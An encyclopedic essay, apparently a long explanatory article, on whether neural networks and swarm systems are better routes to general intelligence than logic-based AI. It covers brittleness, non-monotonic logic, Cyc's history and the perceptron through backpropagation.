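# Neural-network and swarm-style alternatives to logic-based AI as routes to general intelligence

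## What logic-based, connectionist and swarm-style AI are

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds programs to do what people need intelligence for, such as planning a journey or recognising a face. For most of its history, nearly all such programs were narrow, in the way that a chess program could only play chess. General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across most of the fields in which people can. It has been the larger ambition since the 1950s, and researchers have argued for about as long over what kind of machine could have it.

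Logic-based AI, also called symbolic AI, stores knowledge as explicit statements and draws conclusions from them by formal rules. A connectionist system, or artificial neural network, is a network of simple units joined by connections with adjustable numerical weights. In a swarm-style system, behaviour emerges from many units that each act on local information, as ants do, without a central plan or model. For decades, people who favoured neural networks or swarms have claimed that logic was a dead end and that their own approach would lead to general intelligence. Judging that claim requires knowing how each kind of system works, and one small problem is enough to show the difference.

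### Finding the way to the airport

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, consistently held that logical formalisation was the path to human-level AI, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003). His *Programs with Common Sense* (1960) explains the "advice taker", a program he had designed but not yet written, using the problem of getting from a desk at home to the airport.

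The advice taker's memory holds facts: I am at the desk, the desk is at home, the car is at home, and home and the airport are both in the county. McCarthy wrote these as at(I, desk), at(desk, home) and so on. A general rule makes "at" transitive, so if I am at the desk and the desk is at home, I am at home. Two more rules let me walk from where I am to anything else in a walkable place, and drive within a drivable place if I am in the car. Home is walkable and the county is drivable. The goal is to be at the airport, written want(at(I, airport)).

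The program then repeatedly applies one inference rule, which derives Q from P and "if P then Q". It derives that I can walk to the car, that I will then be at the car, and that I can drive from there to the airport. Its eighth conclusion is the command do(go(desk, car, walking)), which the machine carries out.

McCarthy liked that a person could improve such a program just by telling it things. If a bridge closes, someone adds a statement saying so and a rule about closed roads, and the plan changes while everything else stays the same. If there are two roads, someone adds their lengths and a rule for choosing the shorter one. McCarthy admitted that he did not fully know how the program would pick the few premises it needed from its memory. Running the inference step on everything in memory at once would take too long.

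A neural network that chooses between two roads to the airport, A and B, needs two input units, which carry the lengths of the roads, and one output unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes a general scheme in which each unit adds up the signals it receives, each multiplied by the weight of its connection, and a negative weight inhibits the receiving unit. In this example, a total above zero means "take A". The weights start at random, perhaps 0.2 for A and 0.9 for B. If A is 8 kilometres long and B is 5, the total is 0.2 × 8 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.1, so the network wrongly chooses A, the longer road. Training adjusts each weight towards the right answer, here by subtracting a tenth of the length that feeds it, so the weights become −0.6 and 0.4. The total for the same two roads is now −2.8, and the network chooses B. If the lengths are swapped, the total is 0.2, and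 the network correctly chooses A. But if A is 6 kilometres and B is 8, the total is −0.4 and the network chooses the longer road, so training has to continue with more examples until the two weights are nearly equal in size and opposite in sign.

The rule that shorter is better exists in the finished network only as a relation between two numbers, and nobody wrote it down. Networks for harder tasks put layers of "hidden" units between input and output, and then there are far too many weights to read off like this. McCarthy knew of this alternative but passed it over because a small and interesting change in behaviour has no simple representation in a "nerve net", as he called it. You can tell the advice taker about the closed bridge in one sentence, but it is hard to see which weights to change in a network.

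An ant colony can find the shorter of two paths without any ant comparing them. *Swarm intelligence* (Dorigo and Birattari, 2007) describes a 1990 experiment in which Jean-Louis Deneubourg's group gave a colony two paths of different length between its nest and some food. The colony was highly likely to settle on the shorter one. Each ant lays a scent called pheromone as it walks, and at a fork it chooses at random, with the odds tilted towards the stronger scent. If the paths take 5 and 8 minutes to cross, then in 40 minutes an ant that keeps to the short path crosses it eight times, and an ant that keeps to the long path crosses it five times. Scent therefore builds up faster on the short path and draws more ants, which leave more scent, while trails that few ants renew evaporate. Biologists call this stigmergy, coordination through marks left in a shared environment. The colony's choice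 is stored in the scent trail, so it survives the loss of any particular ant.

Neural networks and swarms are not sharply distinct. A scent trail works rather like a connection weight, since experience strengthens or weakens it. Trianni and Tuci (2009), in *Swarm Cognition and Artificial Life*, went much further and proposed studying brains and swarms under one theory. Their best example is how honeybees choose a nest. A scout that finds a good site returns and dances, for longer if the site is better, which recruits other scouts. When enough scouts have gathered at one site, the whole swarm prepares to move there, even if no bee has seen more than one site. One model of this process has the same form as a model neuroscientists use for decisions in the cortex, in which evidence builds up at a steady average rate, with random variation, until it crosses a threshold. The similarity is real,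 but it only covers choosing among a few options, which is a small part of what brains do.

People also dispute the border between networks and logic. Some connectionists, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls implementational, hold that the brain is a neural network that runs a symbol-processing system at a higher level of description. Radical connectionists want to drop symbols from the science of mind altogether. Hybrid systems fall in between, joining neural networks to explicit symbols or logic.

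### Chronology

Some of these dates depend on what one counts. Writers often date McCarthy's paper to 1959, but a progress report by McCarthy and Minsky at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology puts the conference at Teddington, England, in November 1958. The perceptron's date comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias. Rodney Brooks published his robot design in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986). The source for the term "swarm intelligence" is *Collective Complexity out of Individual Simplicity* by the roboticist Alcherio Martinoli. *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols*, in Nautilus, is the source for 2012 as the start of deep learning's dominance.

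| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1957 | Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early neural network |
| 1958 | John McCarthy's proposal for programs with common sense |
| 1970s and 1980s | Expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists |
| 1986 | Connectionist revival: David Rumelhart and James McClelland |
| 1986 | Rodney Brooks's layered robot controller |
| 1989 | The term "swarm intelligence": Gerardo Beni, Susan Hackwood and Jing Wang |
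| 1991 | Ant algorithms: Marco Dorigo, Vittorio Maniezzo and Alberto Colorni |
| 1995 | Particle swarm optimisation: James Kennedy and Russell Eberhart |
| 2012 | Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data |
| 2026 | Agent swarms, teams of language models that use tools and divide a task |

### The argument against logic

Put as numbered steps, the case for the rivals of logic runs as follows.

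1. Logic-based systems are brittle. They fail suddenly on a case slightly outside those for which people built them.
2. The brittleness comes from their being logical and centrally designed.
3. Neural networks and swarm-style systems lack that cause.
4. So they are the better route to general intelligence.
5. The choice of route bears on safety, that is, on whether people can understand and control the result.

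The argument depends mostly on the second premise. The first is an observation, and one can accept it while blaming something else, such as programmers having entered too few facts. The better evidence for the third premise is the way people form concepts. Almost any strict definition of "tiger" has exceptions, such as albinos, and a network can learn graded, statistical patterns that nobody knows how to write as exceptionless rules. Defenders of the third premise tend to cite tolerance of noise and damage instead, but a system can survive damage and still go badly wrong on an unfamiliar case. Neural networks show what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls graceful degradation: noisy input or the loss of some units makes the answers somewhat less accurate, whereas a conventional computer would typically fail outright. Dorigo and Birattari make a similar point about swarms, in which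 a working unit can easily replace a broken one.

As for the fourth premise, a method may lack one fault and have others that are just as bad. The fifth needs its own argument, since nothing about safety follows from the other four. That argument could start from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on logic-based AI, which points out that keeping knowledge in a separate, explicit store lets an expert system explain its conclusions. The entry adds that the products of machine learning offer no obvious way to understand them at that level. Swarms raise a further difficulty because they have no unit in charge that could take orders.

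People did make this argument, or large parts of it. In August 2010 The Economist ran "Riders on a Swarm", an article about Dorigo and others who turn insect behaviour into software. The blog Mind Hacks quoted its introduction, which called the search for AI modelled on human brains "a dismal failure" and credited AI based on ant behaviour with some success. Mind Hacks liked the rest of the article but thought this claim was untrue. It said AI had done very well on limited, well-defined problems, and ant-based methods had opened up a new set of such problems. One was the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route that visits every city on a list once.

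The magazine's contrast does not quite match the numbered argument. The magazine presented the imitation of brains as the failed rival and did not mention logic. On a plain reading, imitating brains includes neural networks, which the fourth premise counts among the winning approaches. Deep learning began its rise two years later.

Eric Bonabeau (2003) quoted the writer Kevin Kelly on a slide for a talk, "Dumb parts, properly connected into a swarm, yield smart results." He then asked how to connect the parts properly and offered social insects as the answer. The clearest statement of the case for neural networks comes from an opponent, Yudkowsky, who summed up their advocates' pitch as the claim that logical systems had failed to produce real AI, that intelligence therefore isn't logical, and that "we need bottom-up techniques, like neural networks". An opponent's summary deserves some suspicion,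 but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes much the same reasoning to the radical connectionists, who took the failure of classical programs to match human flexibility as a sign that studying the mind required a new paradigm.

### What would count as a good track record

Supporters of claims this old will probably have some successes to cite by now, and they can choose the ones that suit them. It helps to decide what would count as convincing evidence before looking at those successes.

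A forecast deserves credit if someone made it before the result was known and named the kind of system, the ability it would have and preferably a date. The defenders of logic made a bold claim of this sort. As quoted by Dreyfus and Dreyfus, the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon proposed that a physical symbol system, a machine that manipulates symbols by formal rules, has everything that general intelligent action requires, and that nothing else could produce it. A single generally intelligent machine that worked some other way would refute the claim that symbols are necessary. The claim that they are sufficient is harder to test because it has no deadline, so no run of failures counts decisively against it. Kelly's line about dumb parts also lacks a deadline, and it is even harder to refute because any swarm that fails can be said not to have been "properly connected".

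The result should also be general. NETtalk, a neural network that Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg built in 1987, learned to pronounce English text fairly well, including text outside its training set. Ant algorithms find short routes that visit every city on a list. Each of these does one job, as does a logic program that plans trips to the airport. Such systems are good evidence that a technique is useful, but only weak evidence about which technique leads to general intelligence.

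Martinoli, who worked on swarms of robots himself, reviewed the 1999 book *Swarm Intelligence* by Bonabeau, Dorigo and Guy Theraulaz and asked for swarm methods to be compared with rival methods on the same tasks. He praised the chapters on ant algorithms because they did this, using standard benchmarks. He was much more critical of the robotics work. Each laboratory used its own control programs, often on its own hardware, for a slightly different task, which made it very difficult to tell whose approach worked better. He also pointed out that the book had overlooked efficient distributed robot controllers developed without the swarm approach.

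One early swarm system, AntNet, does well on this last count. Gianni Di Caro and Dorigo introduced it in 1998 to route packets of data through a network by ant-like rules. Dorigo and Birattari report that it was competitive with many state-of-the-art routing algorithms, especially where traffic changed quickly. This is a proper comparison, though a co-inventor reported it, and routing is a very narrow task.

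## Brittleness in logic-based systems and the attempt to cure it with Cyc

People who believed in logic-based systems complained early on that these systems were brittle. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, praised the expert systems of the day for their performance in their specialities but called nearly all of them brittle. He meant that they were difficult to extend beyond the scope their designers first intended, and that they usually gave no sign of having reached their limits.

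His example was MYCIN, a program from the 1970s that advised doctors on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. It consisted of rules, each with a pattern to match against the facts of the case and an action to carry out if the pattern matched. Used as intended, it scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as specialists. But if a user entered cholera bacteria in the patient's intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before that. MYCIN's rules could refer to bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics but not to illness or death, so the program could not represent what was wrong with its advice.

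A brittle program gives a badly wrong answer, in its usual confident form, to a case just outside those its builders planned for. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat liked to tell of a medical program that diagnosed his rusty car with measles, as Yuxi Liu recounts in *Cyc* (2025), a long critical history of Lenat's work. The user had reported reddish spots, and the program had no rule that cars do not catch diseases. Brittleness is different from ignorance, error and slowness. MYCIN contained nothing about Legionnaires' disease, which doctors came to understand only after the program was complete, and when a user typed in the new bacterium it displayed "unrecognized response". Such ignorance does little harm, because the doctor knows to look elsewhere. An error is a wrong answer to an ordinary case, for instance because somebody mistyped a dose, and a slow program gives the right answer too late.

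How much brittleness matters depends on who uses the program. McCarthy thought it unclear whether MYCIN needed common sense of its own, since a doctor using it would know that cholera patients need treatment for diarrhoea.

### Birds and penguins

One cause of brittleness lies in classical logic itself. Suppose a program's memory holds three rules and a fact:

1. All birds fly.
2. All penguins are birds.
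3. No penguins fly.
4. Tweety is a penguin.

The three rules are consistent by themselves, but they imply that there are no penguins. Adding the fact that Tweety is a penguin creates a contradiction, because Tweety flies according to the rule about birds and does not fly according to the rule about penguins.

In classical logic, any sentence follows from a contradiction. If a knowledge base contains both "Tweety flies" and "Tweety does not fly", the first implies that either Tweety flies or the Moon is cheese. Since Tweety does not fly, the Moon must be cheese. The same two steps prove any other sentence, including both "the patient needs tetracycline" and "the patient does not need tetracycline".

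A programmer could change the first rule to "all birds except penguins fly", but that would still miss ostriches, birds that have lost certain feathers, and exceptions that nobody has thought of yet. The underlying difficulty is that classical logic is monotonic, meaning that adding a premise never removes a conclusion, whereas people take back conclusions all the time. In *Common Sense Reasoning*, a later part of the same lecture, McCarthy gives the example of somebody who knows that McCarthy has a car and concludes that they should ask him for a ride. They drop the idea when they hear that the car is being repaired and take it up again when they hear that it will be ready in half an hour, though neither piece of news contradicts anything they knew before.

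Some researchers concluded that logic was the wrong tool, while others built non-monotonic logics, in which new information can cancel an old conclusion. Raymond Reiter's *A Logic for Default Reasoning* (1980) would replace the first rule with a default: if something is a bird, and nothing in memory implies that it does not fly, conclude that it flies. If the program's only fact about Robin is that Robin is a bird, it concludes that Robin flies. Rule 3 already implies that Tweety does not fly, so the default does not apply to Tweety and no contradiction arises. If someone later adds that Robin is a penguin, the program withdraws the conclusion that Robin flies. McCarthy's own method, circumscription, has a similar effect. It assumes that a property holds for as few things as the stated facts allow. If the property is being an exception to the rule about birds, every bird counts as normal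 until some statement makes it an exception. With either method, people can add exceptions later without rewriting existing statements.

This repair does not resolve every conflict. Richard Nixon was a Quaker and a Republican. If Quakers are pacifists by default and Republicans by default are not, Reiter's logic allows two sets of conclusions, one in which Nixon is a pacifist and one in which he is not, and gives no reason to choose between them. Preferring the more specific rule works for penguins because every penguin is a bird, but it does not help with Nixon because neither group contains the other. Before applying a default, the program also has to establish that nothing in its memory implies the opposite. For first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", no procedure can do this in every case, so the program may never finish.

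### The frame problem and the qualification problem

Defaults matter even more when a program reasons about actions. In McCarthy's plan for getting to the airport, the traveller walks from the desk to the car and then drives. The second step works only if the car is still at home after the walk. A rule that covers only what walking changes does not imply this, obvious as it seems. In 1969, McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem, which is the problem of stating what an action leaves unchanged. They ran into it when a proof about making a telephone call needed the extra assumption that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number.

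The obvious solution, writing down everything that stays the same, takes too many statements. With 10 actions and 50 facts, where each action changes two facts, someone must write 480 statements about what the actions leave unchanged. Reiter showed in 1991 that in many cases one statement per fact is enough, which reduces the 480 statements to 50. Under this statement, the fact holds after an action if the action made it true, or if it was already true and the action did not make it false. The method requires a complete list of what can change each fact, which is easy to write for a warehouse robot but hard for ordinary life.

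Another solution is a default under which facts persist unless something changes them. Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott found a flaw in this in 1986. In their example, somebody loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at a man called Fred. We want to conclude that Fred dies, which involves one exception to persistence because he stops being alive. But if the gun becomes unloaded during the wait for no apparent reason, Fred survives and there is still only one exception. Nothing in the logics they examined favored the first outcome over the second. The general-purpose solution had failed on an example with only three actions, though logicians later found several ways to rule out the second outcome.

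The qualification problem is the difficulty of listing everything that could stop an action from working. The airport plan has a rule that a person in a car can drive within a drivable place. That is false if the battery is flat, there is no fuel, snow has blocked the drive, or someone has stuffed a potato in the exhaust pipe. Nobody can complete this list, and checking every item on it would take too long to catch the flight. A default lets the program assume that the car works unless there is a reason to think otherwise, but the program still needs to recognise such a reason. A puddle under the car matters if it is oil but probably does not if it has been raining, and the default does not contain that information.

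### Three explanations of brittleness

Lenat thought that programs were brittle because they contained too little knowledge. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) observe that when people's specialist knowledge runs out, they fall back on more general knowledge, and then on analogies with distant subjects. A doctor who is stuck might think of treatment as a kind of war and try to contain the infection, but an expert system has nothing to fall back on.

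Lenat had come to this view through two programs. AM, from 1976, started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 rules of thumb, and it rediscovered prime numbers before it stopped producing interesting results. Its successor, EURISKO, could also invent new rules of thumb. With a good deal of help from Lenat, it won a tournament of a space-battle game in 1981 and again in 1982, but eventually it too stopped producing interesting results. According to Liu, Lenat decided that people avoid this because they can draw on a vast stock of everyday knowledge. In 1991 he and Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, went further and proposed that intelligent behaviour requires only enough knowledge, not a sophisticated control structure yet to be discovered. If this is right, brittleness should fade as people add facts, and past some threshold a program should be able to learn the rest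 by reading.

McDermott attributed the brittleness to a reliance on deduction. He had helped to develop non-monotonic logic before he rejected the logic-based approach in *A Critique of Pure Reason* (1987). He argued that writing down common sense as logic is worthwhile only if much of reasoning is deductive or nearly so, and that it is not. For example, a mechanic who hears a rattle and suspects the exhaust has found a plausible explanation, but it does not follow deductively from the evidence. McDermott thought that researchers would have to write programs that do this sort of reasoning, and stop trying to state the knowledge first without regard to how a program would use it. On his account, adding facts to a deductive system should help little, and whatever works should turn out to be special-purpose procedures.

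The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus doubted that anyone could write down common-sense knowledge. From *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) onwards, he argued that everyday understanding is mostly skill. People know how to sit on a chair because they have bodies and have grown up among chairs, and anyone who tries to spell this out as rules soon needs more rules about when the first ones apply. If Dreyfus is right, no one can finish the list of common-sense facts, because each batch exposes more gaps, and the program will still have trouble selecting the facts relevant to a given case.

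### How Cyc works

Lenat set out to test his explanation by trying the cure. In 1984, at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, he started Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand in a form that a computer could reason with. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls this a very classic approach that Aristotle and Leibniz would have recognised in concept. The scale was new. The 1985 plan was to encode a one-volume encyclopedia of about 30,000 articles, most of them a paragraph long, together with the common sense that a reader needs to understand them. Lenat and colleagues estimated that this would take about 150 person-years, spread over roughly a decade, at a paragraph per person per day.

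The plan included a way to tell whether it was failing. In 1985, each new encyclopedia article required dozens of new common-sense concepts. The team guessed that after the first few thousand articles, this would fall to about one new concept for every ten articles. They said that if the number did not fall, that would itself be an interesting finding about common sense. This would have been a good test of Lenat's view against Dreyfus's, but Liu reports that by 1990 the team had switched to encoding what encyclopedias leave out instead of what they contain.

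One of the team's practice texts, "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened," shows why. A reader assumes without thinking that Wellington was still alive and had heard the news. The team wrote down that what famous people do is widely publicised, and that people live for a single continuous stretch of time. Asking why news spreads then led them to curiosity and self-importance, and eventually to drafting a tree of basic human goals. Dreyfus could have used this as an illustration. The team answered that the shallow facts are usually enough, and that a program needs the deeper ones only when the shallow ones fail.

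Cyc's designers also took on the problems with logic described above. They gave up on a single consistent set of statements, and *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) describes sorting statements into contexts, each with its own assumptions. For example, you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, except in the context of heart surgery. Nearly every statement in Cyc is true only by default. When defaults conflict, Cyc collects arguments for and against each answer and generally gives priority to the more specific argument. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the example of Fred, a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. If most Spaniards speak Spanish at home but most people in Vitoria speak Basque, the better argument is that Fred speaks Basque.

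Lenat and Marcus also give a longer example, in which the program must infer whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. The rules are that a daughter is one's child, that people love their children, that a first step is a significant accomplishment, that people who see an event know who did what, that a loved one's accomplishment makes people happy, and that happy people smile. The program assumes that the person is not smiling and combines the rules, two at a time, until it reaches a contradiction. It then rejects the assumption, and the chain of steps also serves as an explanation of the answer.

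Because Cyc's rules are only usually true, its reasoning produces strong arguments rather than proofs, and these arguments get weaker as steps are added. Cyc often builds chains a hundred steps long. If each step independently held 99 percent of the time, the whole chain would hold only about 37 percent of the time. Many steps are more reliable than that, such as those about geography or family relations, but Lenat and Marcus accept that long chains of usually true statements can lead to errors.

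General rules are the most impressive part of the design. Suppose Cyc has to answer whether Bullwinkle the Moose and Mickey Mouse could be the same individual. Storing a fact for every pair of individuals would take more than 10²⁰ facts. Storing one for every pair of species would take fewer, but 10,000 common kinds of living thing still make about 50 million pairs, or 100 million if each pair is counted in both orders, as Lenat and Marcus do. Cyc's builders instead entered the biologists' taxonomy, which takes about 10,000 statements such as "mice are rodents", and added one rule to assume that two groups have no members in common unless one contains the other.

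This works so well because biologists had already arranged living things in a tree, but much of common sense has no such structure. According to a story that Liu repeats, Cyc once concluded that a bronze statue melted into slag was still a statue. Cyc had a rule that bronze stays bronze whether it is solid or liquid, but no rule that a statue has to keep its shape. The bronze rule was general and true, but Cyc applied it just outside the cases its author had in mind.

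Speed was a separate problem, because a general theorem prover, which can in principle derive whatever follows from any set of statements, was hopelessly slow on a memory of this size. The team stored the same knowledge in many different forms, each with its own fast, specialised reasoner. One looks up chains of location, so it can establish in a single step that Austin is in the Milky Way. Others apply the quadratic formula or balance chemical equations. There were 20 reasoners in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. They share intermediate results through a common workspace, a little like an ant colony's stigmergy, although a few supervising modules choose which reasoners to run.

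Cyc kept its general theorem prover as a last resort until the team noticed that it had run out of time on more than a million consecutive queries that called on it. They switched it off in about 2010, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran slightly faster. This is strong evidence for McDermott's view. When a new application ran too slowly, the team asked human experts how they avoided the cumbersome reasoning, and often wrote another special-purpose reasoner based on the answer. A defender can fairly reply that logic still defined what counted as a correct answer and that the reasoners only reached it faster, but this still means that stating the knowledge was not enough.

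### The forecasts and the results

By Liu's count, Cyc grew to about 30 million assertions over four decades and took about $200 million and 2,000 person-years to build. Lenat made many predictions with specific dates during that time, which makes Cyc unusually easy to judge. Liu collected most of the predictions below from books, interviews and lectures.

| Made in | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
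| 1985 | A one-volume encyclopedia encoded in roughly a decade | The team turned to unstated common sense instead |
| 1989–1990 | Enough knowledge by 1995 for Cyc to begin learning by itself; by about 2000, nobody would consider a computer without Cyc | Lenat put the first goal at 95 percent complete in 2015; the second never came close |
| 1995 | "Very high" hopes for language understanding and machine learning within ten years | In 2023 people still checked every new axiom by hand |
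| 2001 | 100 million assertions by 2007, and everything humanity knows by 2011 | About 15 million in 2015 |

Estimates of how much knowledge Cyc needed also kept changing. A 1991 magazine report put the break-even point at 10 million facts. In 1995 Lenat said a million hand-written axioms would be enough for Cyc to learn from text, and Cyc had about a million by then. By 2001 he was aiming for 100 million. In a later essay for Cognitive World, written when Cyc had 15 million items, he still promised to break the brittleness bottleneck "once and for all".

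The one sign that Cyc's growing knowledge made it easier to add more is a fall in the cost of each assertion, which Liu estimates at about $5 between 1990 and 2010 and about $0.70 after 2015. This sevenfold fall is what Lenat's theory would predict, but it is small for a process that was supposed to accelerate, and there are more ordinary explanations. Costs fall with practice in most industries, and many of the later assertions probably came from business customers, whose rules are easier to formalise than common sense.

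The plan failed at reading. Lenat argued in 1995 that a program could work out who "they" are in "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence" only if it already contained facts about police and demonstrators, and that word statistics would not be enough. He therefore expected Cyc to understand language once it had enough facts. Almost three decades and tens of millions of assertions later, Lenat and Marcus conceded that Cyc was certainly not as good with language as ChatGPT, which had learned from text without a hand-built foundation. This is worse for Lenat's theory than the missed dates, because it contradicts the theory's claim that such learning could not get far.

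Cyc's history supports Dreyfus fairly well but does not prove him right. The 1985 plan left out perceptual knowledge such as visual scenes, and Lenat and Marcus allow that even English may be unable to express what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener. Dreyfus said nobody could write down that sort of knowledge. But a shortage of facts would also explain much of what went wrong, and because the team never published how many new concepts each addition required, nobody outside it can tell whether the list of concepts was nearing completion.

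### The case for the defence

Cycorp, the company Lenat founded to develop Cyc, was profitable for most of its life and took about half its revenue from US government agencies and the rest from companies. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes work with the Cleveland Clinic, where doctors could type requests such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" and get back candidates for clinical studies, with the reasoning behind each choice.

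The best evidence for Lenat's view also came from the clinic. He claimed in 2019 that the project had needed 120,000 new assertions, but that 95 percent of the assertions Cyc used to answer the doctors' questions were already in the system. If so, general knowledge carried over to a specialised field, as he had always said it would. But the figure is Lenat's own, and Liu thinks ordinary expert systems and database tools could have done most of what Cycorp sold. Former employees whom Liu quotes from an online forum suspected the same, and said programmers often hand-wrote special code for answers that Lenat believed Cyc had inferred from general principles. These recollections are anonymous, but they fit what Lenat and Marcus say about the specialised reasoners.

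The 1985 plan included an experiment that would have settled whether Cyc cured brittleness: connecting it to existing expert systems and measuring how much they improved. Liu's history reports no such measurement and no score on any public benchmark. Cycorp kept most of its system private, and in 2017 it shut down OpenCyc, a free version with a small part of the contents. Customers may therefore have seen Cyc handle unexpected cases well without saying so in public. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that Cyc had little influence on AI research possibly because it was closed, so its lack of influence may not show that its approach was wrong. Still, Cycorp had strong commercial reasons to publicize a striking demonstration of common sense, and the fact that it hasn't done so in 40 years is some evidence that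 it had none.

Several researchers who knew Cyc well rate it much higher than Liu does. Ken Forbus of Northwestern University, whose group has used Cyc's representations for decades, told Gary Marcus that it was the first demonstration that symbolic reasoning "can scale to capture significant portions of commonsense", which Marcus quoted in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*. Forbus also signed *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025), whose 32 signatories say that the goal of a comprehensive, multi-purpose store of knowledge like Cyc persists in AI. They may be right to want one. Cyc's failure to reach general intelligence does not show that every logic-based system must fail, because Cyc was one project under one leader, who made particular choices about language, secrecy and hand entry.

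### What this leaves of the first two premises

The expert systems that McCarthy described were brittle, and nobody has published good evidence that Cyc escaped the problem. But not all logic-based programs are brittle. McCarthy pointed out that chess programs work without any common sense. The rules of chess cover every position that can arise, so a program cannot fail on a case the rules left out. Brittleness is a problem for programs that use a finite, handwritten list of facts or rules to deal with an open-ended world.

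The second premise blames the brittleness on both logic and central design, which need to be assessed separately. Classical logic's inability to withdraw a conclusion was a fault of logic, and non-monotonic logic partly repaired it. Cyc's experience supports McDermott's narrower claim that general-purpose deduction is too weak a tool for common sense. The most relevant evidence on central design is an aside by Lenat and Marcus, who report that larger teams generally got less done in total because their work lost coherence. A knowledge base that must be coherent is hard for many people to build together, which is a handicap when it has to describe the whole world. This explains why Cyc grew slowly but not why it was brittle, since the melted statue came from a rule that was coherent with the rules around it.

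Logic cannot be the only cause of brittleness, because systems without it are brittle too. Lenat and Marcus report that in 2023 ChatGPT told them Romeo commits suicide at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, but when they then asked whether he dies during the play, it replied that there was no way to know.

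## How neural networks replace written rules with learned weights

A neural network learns from examples, so nobody has to write its rules. If programs are brittle because they rely on finite lists of handwritten facts and rules, learning from examples might avoid the problem. Whether it does depends on what the weights can express and how the network handles cases that were not among its examples.

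### The perceptron and exclusive-or

The simplest form of Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron has a row of input units, each either on (1) or off (0), and a single output unit. The output unit adds up the weights of the inputs that are on and turns on if the total is greater than a number called its threshold.

Training presents one example at a time, along with the right answer. If the perceptron's answer is right, nothing changes. If the output was off and should have been on, each weight from an active input goes up by a small fixed amount and the threshold goes down by the same amount. If the output was on and should have been off, those weights go down and the threshold goes up. Inputs that were off keep their weights because they didn't contribute to the error. The network that chose between two roads to the airport learned by a version of this rule.

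If there is any set of weights that gets every example right, this procedure will eventually find one. But for some very simple tasks there are no such weights. One of them is exclusive-or, in which the output should be on if exactly one of two inputs is on. Call the two weights a and b, and the threshold t. Each possible pair of inputs puts a condition on these numbers:

| First input | Second input | Right output | Condition |
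|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ t |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | a > t |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | b > t |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | a + b ≤ t |

Adding the second and third conditions gives a + b > 2t. By the first condition, t is not negative, so 2t ≥ t and therefore a + b > t. This contradicts the fourth condition, so a perceptron cannot learn exclusive-or however long it is trained.

A second layer solves the problem. Suppose two hidden units each receive both inputs, with weights of 1. One has a threshold of 0.5, so it turns on if at least one input is on. The other has a threshold of 1.5, so it turns on only if both inputs are on. The output unit gives the first hidden unit a weight of 1 and the second a weight of −1, and has a threshold of 0.5. If exactly one input is on, the total is 1 and the output unit turns on. If both are on, the total is 1 − 1 = 0, and if neither is on, the total is also 0, so the output unit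 stays off in both cases.

These weights are easy to choose by hand, but the perceptron rule cannot learn them. The rule requires the right answer for every unit it trains, and the examples give the right answer only for the output, not for the hidden units.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *Perceptrons*, a book of theorems about such machines. Each machine takes a grid of black and white points as input through fixed detectors, and training can change only the weights from the detectors to a single output. Minsky and Papert proved that such a machine can determine whether the number of black points is odd only if at least one detector is connected to every point on the grid. Exclusive-or, the problem the book is often remembered for, is the two-point case. They also proved that, to determine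 whether the black points form one connected shape, a machine needs at least one detector covering a number of points that grows at least as fast as the cube root of the size of the grid.

These theorems do not show that perceptrons are useless. Papert (1988) pointed out in *One AI or Many?* that a small perceptron can easily tell triangles from squares, and that more than half of the book was about surprising things perceptrons can do. The theorems also do not show that networks with more trainable layers have the same limits. Minsky and Papert knew that one could build an entire computer out of threshold units. They suspected that research on networks with more layers would be "sterile", but called this an intuitive judgment and invited others to test it.

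Many readers nevertheless took the book as proof that neural networks were finished. Papert later wrote that he and Minsky had shown "something much less than this". He also admitted to some hostility, partly because he thought misguided applications of neural networks were wasting money and effort. Neither man kept to a purely symbolic approach, and Minsky argued in *Logical vs. Analogical* for building systems from both symbolic and neural-network parts.

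### Backpropagation

Backpropagation is the method that made hidden units trainable. Versions of it existed by 1974, but it became widely known in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams demonstrated it. They replaced the sudden threshold with a smooth curve. A small change to a weight usually has no effect on the output of a threshold, so there is no way to tell whether the change was in the right direction. The smooth curve makes the output change slightly too, and calculus gives the size and direction of that change.

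A common choice of curve is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the total input to the unit. The result is close to 0 if z is very negative, 0.5 if z is zero, and close to 1 if z is large. If the unit's output is y, the slope of the curve at that point is y(1 − y). Training then repeats four steps:

1. Run the network forward on an example and record the output of every unit.
2. Compare the final output with the right answer.
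3. Work backwards through the layers, calculating how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly.
4. Move every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.

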